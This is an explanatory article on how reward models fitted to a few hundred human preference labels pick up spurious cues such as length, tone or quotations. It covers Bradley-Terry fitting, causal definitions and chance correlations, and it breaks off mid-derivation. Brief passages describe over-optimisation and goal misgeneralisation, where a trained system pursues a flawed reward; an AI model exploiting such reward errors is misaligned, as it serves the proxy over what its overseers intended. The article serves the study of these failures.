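# Spurious cues in reward models trained on a few hundred human judgments

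## How a reward is learned from a few hundred judgments

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns a single score to an output, such as a summary or an answer to a question, to predict how a particular person or panel would judge it. Developers build reward models because human judgment is slow and costly. A person can compare a few hundred texts in a week, while a generator (the model or search procedure that produces the outputs) may need many thousands of scores before it improves. The reward model supplies those scores instead, so any error in predicting the person's judgments affects what the generator produces.

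A reward model trained on only a few hundred judgments is especially likely to give high scores for features that merely accompany what the evaluator values, such as length, a turn of phrase or the source of a text. Researchers call these features spurious cues. How they affect the score depends on the short calculation that turns judgments into scores.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for the same request and a label that records which one the evaluator prefers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought this method to modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains, and were just as useful for learning. Evaluators could also mark two outputs as equally good,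 which counted as half a vote for each. If they marked a pair as impossible to compare, the researchers dropped it.

To turn such labels into scores, most developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of output A. The Bradley-Terry model then sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of 2 gives A an 88% chance of winning. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to predict who wins from the gap in points between two players.

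The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions, so a score of 3.2 means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, therefore recommends that developers test a reward model by how it orders unseen pairs and how it behaves in use, and that they not read its raw score as an amount of value.

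The formula also predicts noisier labels when two outputs are closer in value, which matches how annotators behave. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova and Kochmar, 2026), four annotators compared possible tutor replies to a pupil's mistake. When the two replies' preliminary scores differed by more than half a point, the annotators always agreed. On closer pairs, their agreement fell to a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. People also make mistakes on easy pairs, which the plain formula hardly allows for, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human had answered at random.

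The scores are unknown at the start, so training searches for the r that makes the recorded labels most probable. If the judgments are independent, the probability of the whole set is the product of the probabilities of the individual labels. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard derivation showing that maximizing this product is equivalent to minimizing the following sum, called the loss.

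L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))

The sum runs over all training pairs, where y⁺ is the output the evaluator preferred and y⁻ is the other. A few values show how the term for a single pair behaves.

| Lead of A over B, r(A) − r(B) | Predicted chance that A wins | Loss if the evaluator chose A | Loss if the evaluator chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
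| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

A confident error raises the loss much more than a confident correct prediction lowers it. Even after the model orders every training pair correctly, doubling all the scores still lowers the loss a little, though never quite to zero. Without a limit, training would keep inflating the scores, so developers usually add a penalty on the size of the model's weights. This penalty, called regularisation, matters a lot when there are few labels.

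### A fixed embedding and a linear head

So far r could be any function. In practice developers compute it with a pretrained language model, a neural network already trained to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The network processes the request and the output together and produces a long list of numbers at each word or word fragment. Developers commonly use the list at the final position as the embedding of the output, written e(A). Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, use embeddings of 4,096 numbers from a network with eight billion parameters.

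The cheapest way to get a score from an embedding is to leave the network as it is and train only a small part on top, the reward head. A linear head has one weight for each number in the embedding. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, so r(A) = w·e(A). Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the two scores merge:

r(A) − r(B) = w·e(A) − w·e(B) = w·(e(A) − e(B)) = w·Δ,

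P(A preferred to B) = σ(w·Δ).

Fitting the reward is ordinary logistic regression. Each preference pair contributes one row of data, the difference Δ between the two outputs' embeddings, and the label is which output the judge preferred. There is no intercept, because a constant added to both scores cancels. Anything the embedding encodes identically for both outputs also cancels. For example, if two summaries of the same article differ in length and accuracy, their shared topic contributes nothing to the fit.

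During training, each pair adds a multiple of its Δ (winner minus loser) to w. The multiple is larger when the current w gives the recorded label a lower probability. If w starts at zero, it ends as a weighted sum of the differences in the training set. Anything that distinguished winners from losers in those pairs can enter the weights, even if the evaluator didn't care about it, because the labels record only which item won.

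Accuracy on the training pairs is a poor guide to how well this has worked. With 4,096 weights and 300 pairs, there is almost always some w that orders every training pair correctly. Developers therefore set some pairs aside and report held-out accuracy, the share of these unseen pairs that the model orders as the evaluator did (those with w·Δ > 0). On a dataset with many users, Eldagla and colleagues found that a weakly regularised method ordered 99.5% of its training pairs correctly but only 61% of unseen ones. Their own method, which was more strongly regularised, ordered 72.5% of training pairs and 67% of unseen pairs correctly.

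Held-out accuracy between 60% and 70% is sometimes a sign of a poor reward model, but disagreement in the labels also limits how high accuracy can go. When Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) checked their data on summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons.

### Training the whole network instead

Stiennon and colleagues added a linear head with random starting weights to a language model, then trained the whole model to predict the human choices, using the same loss. The models in their main experiments had up to 6.7 billion parameters. Because the embedding now changes during training, the model can form new features for the task as well as weigh the ones it already has, and the fit is no longer a logistic regression. This method also takes far more data and computing. Their published dataset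 holds 64,832 comparisons, and labelling the training set took thousands of hours.

Intermediate options include replacing the linear head with a small neural network, or adjusting the earlier layers slightly with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone. *OR Else* (2026) describes a head of about one million parameters on top of a frozen language model. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared training times on 10,000 samples. A small network on stored embeddings took 28 seconds on an ordinary processor, while LoRA on a model with two billion parameters took 4,755 seconds on a graphics card. They also found that the embedding-based models were as good or better when labels were few or unreliable, though not on every dataset.

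### Where label sets this small come from

Large laboratories train reward models on far more than a few hundred judgments. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI's InstructGPT used comparisons on 33,000 prompts for its reward model, and the open Tülu 3 recipe uses about a million preference pairs. Small sets arise when the only judgments that matter come from someone with little time to give them.

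Sometimes the judgments come from one person with a clear idea of what they want. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in under an hour. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a drone to fly loops from 1,000 labels by a single annotator. The whole session, including training, took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The annotator had earlier written a reward formula for the manoeuvre by hand, but it agreed with their own choices only 60.7% of the time, excluding ties. This is a fair argument for collecting labels rather than relying on a handwritten formula.

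Texts in a specialist field take longer to compare than video clips of a second or two, so annotators label fewer of them. The four annotators in Petukhova and Kochmar's tutoring study labelled between 135 and 155 pairs each. The researchers kept these human judgments for testing and trained their reward models on pairs that they had ranked automatically or generated with a language model. This was a sensible way to save annotators' time, but it means the training labels did not come from the people whose judgments were used for testing.

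Labels are even more limited when a reward model learns one person's taste, because only that person can supply them. Eldagla and colleagues drew 200 users from Community Alignment, a large preference dataset, after dropping everyone with fewer than 50 usable pairs. The median user had 225. PRISM, another preference dataset, has roughly a tenth as much data per user. Experimenters also limit the data on purpose. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) reports tests with Reddit raters who had each labelled about 3,750 pairs of summaries, but the experiment used only 100 or 150 pairs per person for training.

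Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, train a linear classifier on the internal activations of a language model, using roughly 100 to 500 labelled pairs. They propose this as an alternative to labelling by a strong language model. They argue that such labelling fails in cultural, subjective or personal matters, where labels are scarce, because the labelling model's own preferences affect its labels.

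### How a generator uses the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. The generator produces N outputs for one request, the reward model scores them all, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Tao, Du and Li (2025) use N = 16 in *Limited Preference Data?*. Scoring is fast with stored embeddings and a small head. Sun and colleagues report that 500 outputs for each of 2,000 requests take about a minute. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so with a linear head, only the direction of w affects which output is chosen.

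Selection leaves the generator unchanged. To change it, a developer can train it to imitate the selected outputs, as Tao and colleagues did with the best of 16 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Galatolo and Beloucif instead used their small classifier to label up to 50,000 new pairs and trained the generator on those labels as if people had given them.

In reinforcement learning the reward acts on the generator directly. The generator produces an output, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. This repeats many thousands of times. Stiennon and colleagues did not maximise the learned reward alone. They maximised

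R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where x is the request, y the output, π the generator in training and π₀ the generator before training began. The second term is a penalty that grows when the generator makes an output much more probable than it was at the start, and β sets its strength. The penalty preserves some variety and keeps the outputs close to the kind that the reward model saw in training. Here the size of the scores matters as well as their order, since doubling r has the same effect as halving the penalty.

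All these methods optimise for outputs with high learned reward, and they can continue to do so after true value stops rising, which is called over-optimisation.

### One editor and 300 pairs

In an invented example, an editor compares 300 pairs of short summaries. Both summaries in a pair cover the same article, and the editor marks the better one. At two minutes a pair, this takes ten hours, about as much time as a busy expert might agree to give.

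A pretrained language model, whose weights stay fixed, turns each summary and its article into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. For each of the 300 pairs, the developer subtracts the rejected summary's embedding from the preferred summary's, which gives a table with 300 rows and 4,096 columns. The developer then fits a logistic regression to this table, with a penalty on large weights. The 4,096 fitted weights are the reward head.

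The editor judges another 60 pairs, drawn in the same way, which the developer keeps out of training. If the reward model ranked 45 of them as the editor did, its held-out accuracy would be 75%. The generator is a language model that writes several summaries of each new article, and the reward head selects the one readers get.

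## What makes a cue spurious

Suppose that in most of the editor's 300 pairs, the summary the editor preferred also had more direct quotations. The fitted weights will then favour quotations, and held-out accuracy may rise because of it. But if replacing a quotation with a plain paraphrase, and changing nothing else, would leave the summary just as good, then quotations are a spurious cue and favouring them is a mistake. The 300 pairs do not show whether the paraphrased summary would be as good.

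### Changing the cue alone

Write V(A) for the value of an output A by the standard the evaluator means to apply, and A(c) for the same output with one property set to level c. For a given kind of request, a property is a spurious cue if it predicts the labels in the training set and yet

V(A(c)) = V(A(c′))

for any two levels c and c′. This equation concerns the outputs themselves. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the matching condition for a model: a predictor f is counterfactually invariant to a property if f(A(c)) = f(A(c′)). A reward model that breaks the second equation where the first one holds has learned a shortcut. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives the example of mathematical tasks, where a change in length alone may shift the predicted reward a good deal although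 the solution is no better.

Others define the term differently. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, whether it comes from coincidence or a third variable. Very few of the machine-learning papers they reviewed used a formal causal definition. In most, researchers judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, held up on new data, matched what a human would use, or did harm.

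A cue can be spurious by one of these criteria and not by another. One of Bell and Wang's examples is the link between the tidal range and the brightness of the night. Both follow the phase of the moon, so each reliably predicts the other, although changing the tide would not change the light. The correlation is good enough for someone who only wants a forecast. But developers also use a reward model to change what a generator produces, and adding quotations to make a summary better would be like raising the tide to brighten the night. This is the main reason to prefer the causal definition here, even for cues that predict unseen labels well.

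The definition is hard to apply because nobody can change one property of a text without changing others. Removing a quotation, for example, also changes the length and rhythm. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, call ideal textual counterfactuals intractable and use a language model to write approximate ones.

### What labels can reveal about causes

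The developer mostly has labels rather than experiments, so it matters when labels alone are enough. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats this question the way medical researchers treat a drug trial. The request x and the two outputs y and y′ are the treatment, and the label is the outcome. Every possible pair has a label L(x; y, y′) that the evaluator would give if asked, but the developer sees it only for the pairs that the evaluator judged.

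Three assumptions connect the labels on record with the ones nobody collected:

- Consistency: the recorded label is the one the evaluator would give to that pair.
- Unconfoundedness: no hidden factor affects both which pairs an evaluator sees and how they judge them.
- Positivity: every pair has some chance of appearing.

If all three hold, the observed average is also the causal one:

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′].

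Unconfoundedness fails easily when people write their own requests. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and also like detailed answers. A model trained on their labels may learn to reward jargon for all users. Using a single editor to judge randomly drawn articles avoids this particular problem, but it could return if the editor chooses the articles and picks technical ones when in the mood for detail.

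Positivity is unrealistic for whole texts because almost no text appears twice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two assumptions about features. Latent sufficiency means that a text affects the evaluator's reward only through a limited set of features, such as accuracy and tone. Latent positivity means that every combination of those features has some chance of appearing. Complete answers are rarely succinct, for example, so a sample may contain almost none that are both. It is then hard to tell from the labels which of the two properties the evaluator was rewarding.

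To measure the harm done when two qualities are correlated in training data, researchers generated labels for UltraFeedback, a large dataset of rated answers. They used a fixed formula that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters, then varied how strongly the two were correlated in the training pairs.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on unseen pairs of the same kind | Accuracy where the correlation was negative |
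|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Held-out accuracy barely changed, while accuracy on pairs that broke the pattern fell by almost seven points. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the third row is close to ordinary practice. Both features were causal in this experiment, and the reward model only had to divide the weight between them. A spurious cue should get no weight, but dividing the weight correctly is just as difficult.

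Because the framework's outcomes are labels, it can at best identify what causes the evaluator's choice, and a property can change that choice without changing the value of what is being judged.

### Who or what is at fault

The simplest case is a cue the evaluator never noticed. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes question-answering data in which 90% of the correct answers, and none of the incorrect ones, contain an irrelevant date such as 1947. Removing the date changes neither the answer's value nor a careful evaluator's choice, so a correct reward model should ignore it. The evaluator judged properly and the training procedure fitted the labels it had, so the fault lies in the sample.

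A cue like this does not always hurt performance. Shuieh and colleagues put such patterns into 10% or 90% of their training examples, then fine-tuned language models directly on those examples, without a separate reward model. At 90%, accuracy fell sharply on some tasks but held steady or rose slightly on others.

Length is harder to classify because it is sometimes part of quality. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes a feature's probability of necessity from its probability of sufficiency. The first is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. The second is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. In a film review, the director's name has a low probability of both. The word "not" is often necessary, since removing it can reverse the meaning, but it is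 far from sufficient. Length is similar in a summary of a long court ruling. Cutting the summary from 90 words to 30 will probably lose something the reader needs, but adding 60 words to a bad summary won't make it good.

Longer text is usually more valuable because it contains more detail, not because of its length. Veitch and colleagues describe a similar chain in product reviews, where an enthusiastic customer may write a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful for that reason. Padding is a good check. If adding words without adding information does not raise the value, length itself contributed nothing. But length itself matters when there is a limit, as when Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (words or word fragments). Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also note that the best level of conciseness differs between summarisation and creative writing.

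A correct reward model should therefore reward the detail a request needs and give no flat bonus for length. A linear head applies the same weight to a number that tracks length, whatever the request, so it can do this only if other numbers in the embedding already encode how well the length suits the request.

A flat length bonus can come from the sample or from the model. Joshi and colleagues explain that a model may rely too much on a necessary feature because the training data ties it too closely to the label, or because the model fails to learn how it combines with other features. They also show that changing the feature alone is a poor test of this over-reliance, because a good model's prediction should change too. The alternative is to hold the feature fixed and vary the rest, but this introduces new difficulties. They tried it on a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows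 from another and may rely too much on shared words. On sentence pairs that shared most of their words but did not follow from each other, the same model scored 56.2% on one test set and 93.6% on another. The harder set also required grammatical knowledge that was rare in the training data.

A model can also pick the right feature and use it in the wrong form. A robot that feeds a patient should reduce the distance between spoon and mouth, |d|. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) found that a reward model had instead learned to favour a smaller signed difference d, which is negative behind the patient's head. The two values are equal in front of the face, where nearly all the training examples took place.

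The definition applies to only part of the spoon's position: the side of the mouth it is on. Moving the spoon changes the value when it changes the distance from the mouth. If the spoon switches sides but stays five centimetres away, a standard based on distance gives the same value, while the learned score rises. Summaries can go wrong in the same way. If every summary in the training set is too long, "shorter is better" fits all the labels, and a model that learns this rule gives an empty page the best possible score. The model is wrong, though the sample gave it no reason to learn anything else. A correct reward model should still use length but change how the score depends on it.

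### What the evaluator chose, or what they would endorse

Now suppose the editor sincerely says that tone shouldn't matter if the facts are right, but picks the more confident of two summaries that differ only in tone. Here the confident tone does cause the label. A larger, better-designed sample would only confirm this, because any fault is in the editor's judgments. The tone is still a spurious cue by the definition above, because V refers to the standard the editor means to apply.

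Some people would deny that there is any fault. *Preference Identification* (2018), an economics paper about recovering preferences from a finite number of choices, reports that some economists think of a preference as something inside a person that produces choices, while others argue that preferences are just choices. On the second view, the editor likes confident summaries, and a reward model that ignores tone gets the editor's preferences wrong. This view also has a practical argument in its favor, because the choices are on record, while a developer who corrects them needs another source for the correction and may easily fall back on their own taste.

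Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the answer depends on which of three purposes the labels serve. Under "extension", annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, so the designers may overrule any label they disagree with. OpenAI's InstructGPT team worked largely this way. They wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they chose annotators partly for their agreement with the researchers. Under "evidence", a label is testimony about some fact, such as whether an answer is harmful. Coyne puts Anthropic's early work in this category, because crowdworkers there mostly interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. A known bias weakens testimony, so it seems reasonable to give that testimony less weight. Under "authority", a label carries weight because of who gave it, as a vote does, and overruling it defeats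 the purpose. Coyne doubts that being an annotator is enough to give one person such authority.

The editor's case fits "extension" best, with one change of roles. The labels extend the editor's judgment to summaries they will never have time to read, while the developer only builds the tool. So the editor, but not the developer, may overrule the editor's labels.

More data cannot replace that decision. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function R (what they want) and a planner p (how they turn wants into actions, mistakes included). Only the resulting behaviour, p(R), is visible, and for any behaviour and any R, some planner would produce that behaviour from R. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help, because a plausible pair (p, R) has a counterpart of similar complexity in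 which the person wants the opposite and reliably acts against it. For example, an editor who values confidence and chooses well leaves the same labels as one who doesn't value it but is swayed by it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that telling such cases apart requires assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which observation cannot supply.

The evaluator can supply some of them, but there is little evidence on how well this works. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports a study in which nine people discussed moral dilemmas with a system for about 18 minutes on average. Reward models built from this structured reflection predicted the participants' own labels with 65% accuracy, against 53% for a baseline. The result is weak because there were only nine participants. The study also measures success by the labels, so it shows at most that reflection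 helps to predict choices, not which to trust when a person's reflections and choices conflict. People can be quite wrong about what they want when they describe it in general terms, as with the drone annotator from the previous section, whose handwritten reward formula often contradicted their own choices.

With a few hundred labels, a workable compromise is for the developer to show the editor a pair of summaries that differ only in tone, point out the difference, and ask whether it should count. This avoids part of the drone annotator's problem because the editor judges a concrete case instead of stating a general theory of good summaries. If the editor still prefers the confident version, tone is a causal feature and the reward model should keep it. If the editor says tone shouldn't have affected the choice, it is a spurious cue, however many labels it produced. The editor may give whichever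 answer sounds more respectable, and no procedure removes that risk entirely.

### Related terms

Several other names cover nearby problems, and authors often swap them.

Overfitting is a gap between a model's accuracy on its training pairs and its accuracy on unseen pairs. A spurious cue may not produce this gap. Tien and colleagues trained reward models that ordered more than 90% of unseen pairs correctly, almost the same share as in training, but optimising for the models' scores still led to bad behaviour. A cue that predicts the training labels only by chance is spurious and also causes overfitting, because it fails on unseen pairs.

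*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. It mostly discusses classifiers, and a classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows does not alter the photographs it is given. But a generator's outputs change in response to the reward, so a reward model can create the conditions in which its own shortcut fails. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) extends the term to reward models' use of length, tone and agreement with the user.

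In reward misspecification, the stated objective itself is wrong. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) studies deliberately flawed reward formulas, such as ones with the right goals but the wrong weights. A reward model can learn a spurious cue even when every label is right. Not everyone keeps this distinction, though. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) applies "misspecified" to a learned reward that mixes true acceptability with a spurious feature.

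The term "causal confusion" comes from research on imitation, where a model learns which action to take but mistakes the reason an expert took it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a driving model that brakes only when the dashboard brake light is already on. Because a reward model learns a score rather than actions, *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) calls the same kind of error in reward learning "reward confusion".

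A spurious cue is an error in the reward itself, so a generator that pursues the reward faithfully will still go wrong. Goal misgeneralisation is a fault in the system that the reward trains, and it can occur even if the reward is perfect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took the wrong order, the agent kept following and collected penalties. One system can have both faults. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes this point about misspecified and misgeneralised goals.

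## Cues that predict the labels by chance

Suppose the editor had ignored the summaries and tossed a coin for each of the 300 pairs. Any cue that matched the labels would then do so by chance, but a reward head trained on these labels could still order all 300 training pairs "correctly". Real labels also reflect what the editor responds to, but some cues still match them by chance. These chance matches exist only in the sample and weaken as more labels are added, but they are still large at a few hundred labels.

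### A linear head can fit coin flips

The head matches a label when w·Δ, the gap between the two summaries' scores, has the right sign. It matches all 300 labels if w·Δ equals +1 for each pair where the editor chose A and −1 for each pair where the editor chose B. These conditions are 300 linear equations in 4,096 unknown weights, and they have a solution for every possible set of labels as long as no pair's Δ is a weighted sum of the other pairs' Δs.

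A labelling is linearly separable if some w reproduces all of it. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the separable labellings of N points in d dimensions, including the case where points outnumber dimensions. The points must be in general position, which means that every set of d or fewer is linearly independent. The count is

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)].

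Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Take a separable labelling of N points and add one more point. If a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, a slight tilt puts the point on either side, so the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(N, d−1) of the old labellings count twice:

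C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1).

For three points in a plane, this formula gives 4 + 2 = 6 separable labellings out of 8. When there are no more points than dimensions, all 2^N labellings are separable. For the editor's pairs, that is 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Some labellings become inseparable only if the developer greatly compresses the embedding.

| Numbers in the embedding | Share of all labellings of 300 pairs that a linear head can fit |
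|---|---|
| 300 or more | 100% |
| 170 | 99% |
| 150 | 50% |
| 130 | 1% |
| 100 | about 3 in a billion |

A perfect fit would be strong evidence that the labels follow some pattern in the embedding if each summary had 100 numbers, but it is no evidence with 4,096. A linear model has an even chance of perfectly fitting random labels when there are two pairs per weight, however many weights it has. Cover proposed this ratio as the natural capacity of a linear unit. For the full embedding, it works out to 8,192 pairs.

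Real embeddings don't fill their space evenly, and Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) extended the count to such data in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*. They found that the capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions spanned by any non-negligible part of the data, regardless of the embedding's length. This result is of limited help to the developer, because coin flips would become hard to fit only if the embedding differences spanned no more than about 150 dimensions, and even a tiny variation along a direction counts towards the span.

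Perfect fits also differ in how they label new pairs. Cover called a new point ambiguous if two separating boundaries put it on opposite sides. When there are fewer pairs than weights, every new pair in general position is ambiguous. In high dimensions, the ambiguous share stays close to 100% up to two pairs per weight, then falls as 1/(β − 1), where β is the number of pairs per weight. The full embedding would need about 12,300 pairs to reduce the share to half and 45,000 to reduce it to a tenth.

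A reward head can predict a new pair correctly even when the training labels are consistent with either answer. Cover averaged over all separable labellings, most of which look random, and left out the tendency of training algorithms to place the boundary midway between the two groups. A reward head trained on 300 real labels can therefore do much better than chance on new pairs. That accuracy comes from the embedding and the tendency toward small weights, since the labels alone do not determine the answer for any new pair.

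### The best of many irrelevant cues

A penalty on large weights rules out the more convoluted fits, and the head then relies on the cues that match the labels best, some of which will be irrelevant. A single irrelevant cue, chosen before seeing the labels, agrees with 300 coin flips about 50% of the time, give or take 3 percentage points, but the best of several thousand such cues agrees considerably more often.

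Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, worked out how much better. Let p be the number of cues, all independent of the labels and of each other, and let n be the number of labels. If R is the largest correlation between any cue and the labels, in either direction, then for large p

n·R² ≈ 2 ln p − ln(ln p),

plus a random term that does not grow with p. Dropping the smaller term leaves a handy rule, R ≈ √(2 ln p / n). For a cue that always favours one of the two summaries, a correlation of R means agreement with a share (1 + R)/2 of the labels. If all 4,096 numbers in the embedding were irrelevant and independent, the rule would give the following.

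| Labels | Correlation of the best irrelevant cue | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.24 | 62% |
| 3,000 | 0.07 | 54% |
| 30,000 | 0.02 | 51% |

The rule gives slightly high values. With the smaller term included, the correlation at 300 labels is 0.22 and the agreement is 61%. A cue chosen in advance would agree with at least 62% of 300 coin flips less than once in 20,000 tries, but a developer who scans the embedding for the best predictor should expect to find a cue with close to 62% agreement every time.

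Weak causal features are hard to distinguish from these cues. Suppose the editor likes a clear opening sentence, and the summary with the clearer opening wins 60% of all comparisons. In a sample of 300, this feature will usually agree with between 54% and 66% of the labels, so the best irrelevant cue will often predict the labels just as well. With 30,000 labels, the difference would be clear, because the feature would agree with about 60% of them and the best irrelevant cue with about 51%.

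A linear head can make the problem worse by combining cues. For the best combination of s independent cues, Fan and colleagues show that n·R² behaves like the sum of the s largest of p squared draws from a standard normal distribution. With p = 4,096 and n = 300, ten irrelevant cues together reach a correlation of about 0.6 with coin flips. In a genetics example, Fan and colleagues predicted the activity of one gene in 90 people from 47,292 other measurements. A standard method selected 25 of these, and the fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones. They argue that such a figure means little without a comparison to the best 25-variable fit to pure noise. A developer can make the same comparison by shuffling the labels and refitting, which is called a label-permutation test.

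The numbers in an embedding are not independent, so the effective p is below 4,096. This has a limited effect on the best chance correlation, which depends on p only through its logarithm. Fan and colleagues simulated 1,000 cues, first all independent and then with 500 of them correlated with each other at 0.8, and the distribution of the best chance correlation seemed to change only slightly. Halving the best chance correlation in the editor's data would require either reducing the effective p from 4,096 to 8 or collecting four times as many labels.

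Regularisation lowers the effective number further, and its effect is easiest to calculate for a close relative of the reward head. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse linear regression with a squared penalty on the weights, known as ridge regression. Let v_j be the variance of the data along direction j. The penalty then acts as if it multiplied the fitted signal along that direction by v_j/(v_j + τ), where the threshold τ solves

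1 − λ/τ = (1/n) × Σ v_j/(v_j + τ)

and λ is the strength of the penalty. The sum on the right serves as a count of the directions still in play. Since λ and τ are positive, it is always smaller than n, however long the embedding.

For example, suppose 50 directions have variance 1 and the other 4,046 have variance 0.01. A penalty of λ = 0.78 with 300 pairs gives τ = 1. Each strong direction then counts as a half and each weak one as about a hundredth, for a total of roughly 65. Using 65 for p in the rule above lowers the best chance correlation from 0.24 to 0.17. This is only a rough guide, because the two counts are defined differently.

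The penalty has a drawback when a cue is correlated with a causal feature. Splitting weight between two correlated features gives a smaller sum of squares than putting it all on one, so the penalty favours using both. Bombari and Mondelli proved that the penalty with the lowest error on unseen data of the same kind lies in a range where a stronger penalty still increases reliance on the spurious feature. Their theory assumes Gaussian data and a squared loss, although they saw the same pattern in image experiments. A developer who tunes the penalty by held-out accuracy may therefore remove many small chance cues but strengthen one large shortcut.

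### Counterexamples count for more than labels

Suppose the summary with more direct quotations won in 285 of the editor's 300 pairs, or 95%. Chance alone would almost never produce this result if the cue varied independently of the editor's choices, so part of the link must come from how the pairs were produced. The next section covers correlations that persist with more data. How well a small sample exposes them still depends partly on luck, because only the other 15 pairs show that the editor was judging something else. Another 300 pairs from the same source could easily contain 8 such counterexamples, or 22.

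The number of labels is a poor guide to the number of counterexamples to a cue. A set of 1,000 pairs in which 99% agree with the cue has only 10 counterexamples, fewer than the 15 in the editor's 300 pairs. A head that used only quotations would be right on 95% of the editor's pairs, and the remaining loss would come from those 15.

A classifier can use a spurious cue even when a causal feature explains all 300 labels and 15 examples contradict the cue. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied why this happens, using linear classifiers on deliberately easy tasks in which the causal features predict every label and the cue takes only two values. They found two mechanisms that lead classifiers to use the cue.

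Nagarajan and colleagues call the first of these geometric skew, and it affects maximum-margin classifiers. Such a classifier uses the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1 on the correct side. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches this solution on separable data if training runs long enough. In experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues observed that fitting more examples takes larger weights, perhaps because a larger sample contains more hard cases. Fitting 15 pairs through the causal features therefore takes much smaller weights than fitting 300. The classifier keeps its overall weights smallest by using the cue to fit the 285 pairs that agree with it and putting small weights on the other features to fit the 15 exceptions.

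An extreme case makes the saving easy to calculate. Let the cue be +1 when it favours the winner and −1 when it favours the loser, and let s be its weight. Suppose that, apart from the cue, each pair's difference has length 10 and points in a direction of its own. Covering a lead of m in one of those directions adds m²/100 to the sum of squared weights. The other features must supply a lead of 1 − s in the 285 agreeing pairs and 1 + s in the 15 counterexamples, so the total is

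s² + [285(1 − s)² + 15(1 + s)²]/100.

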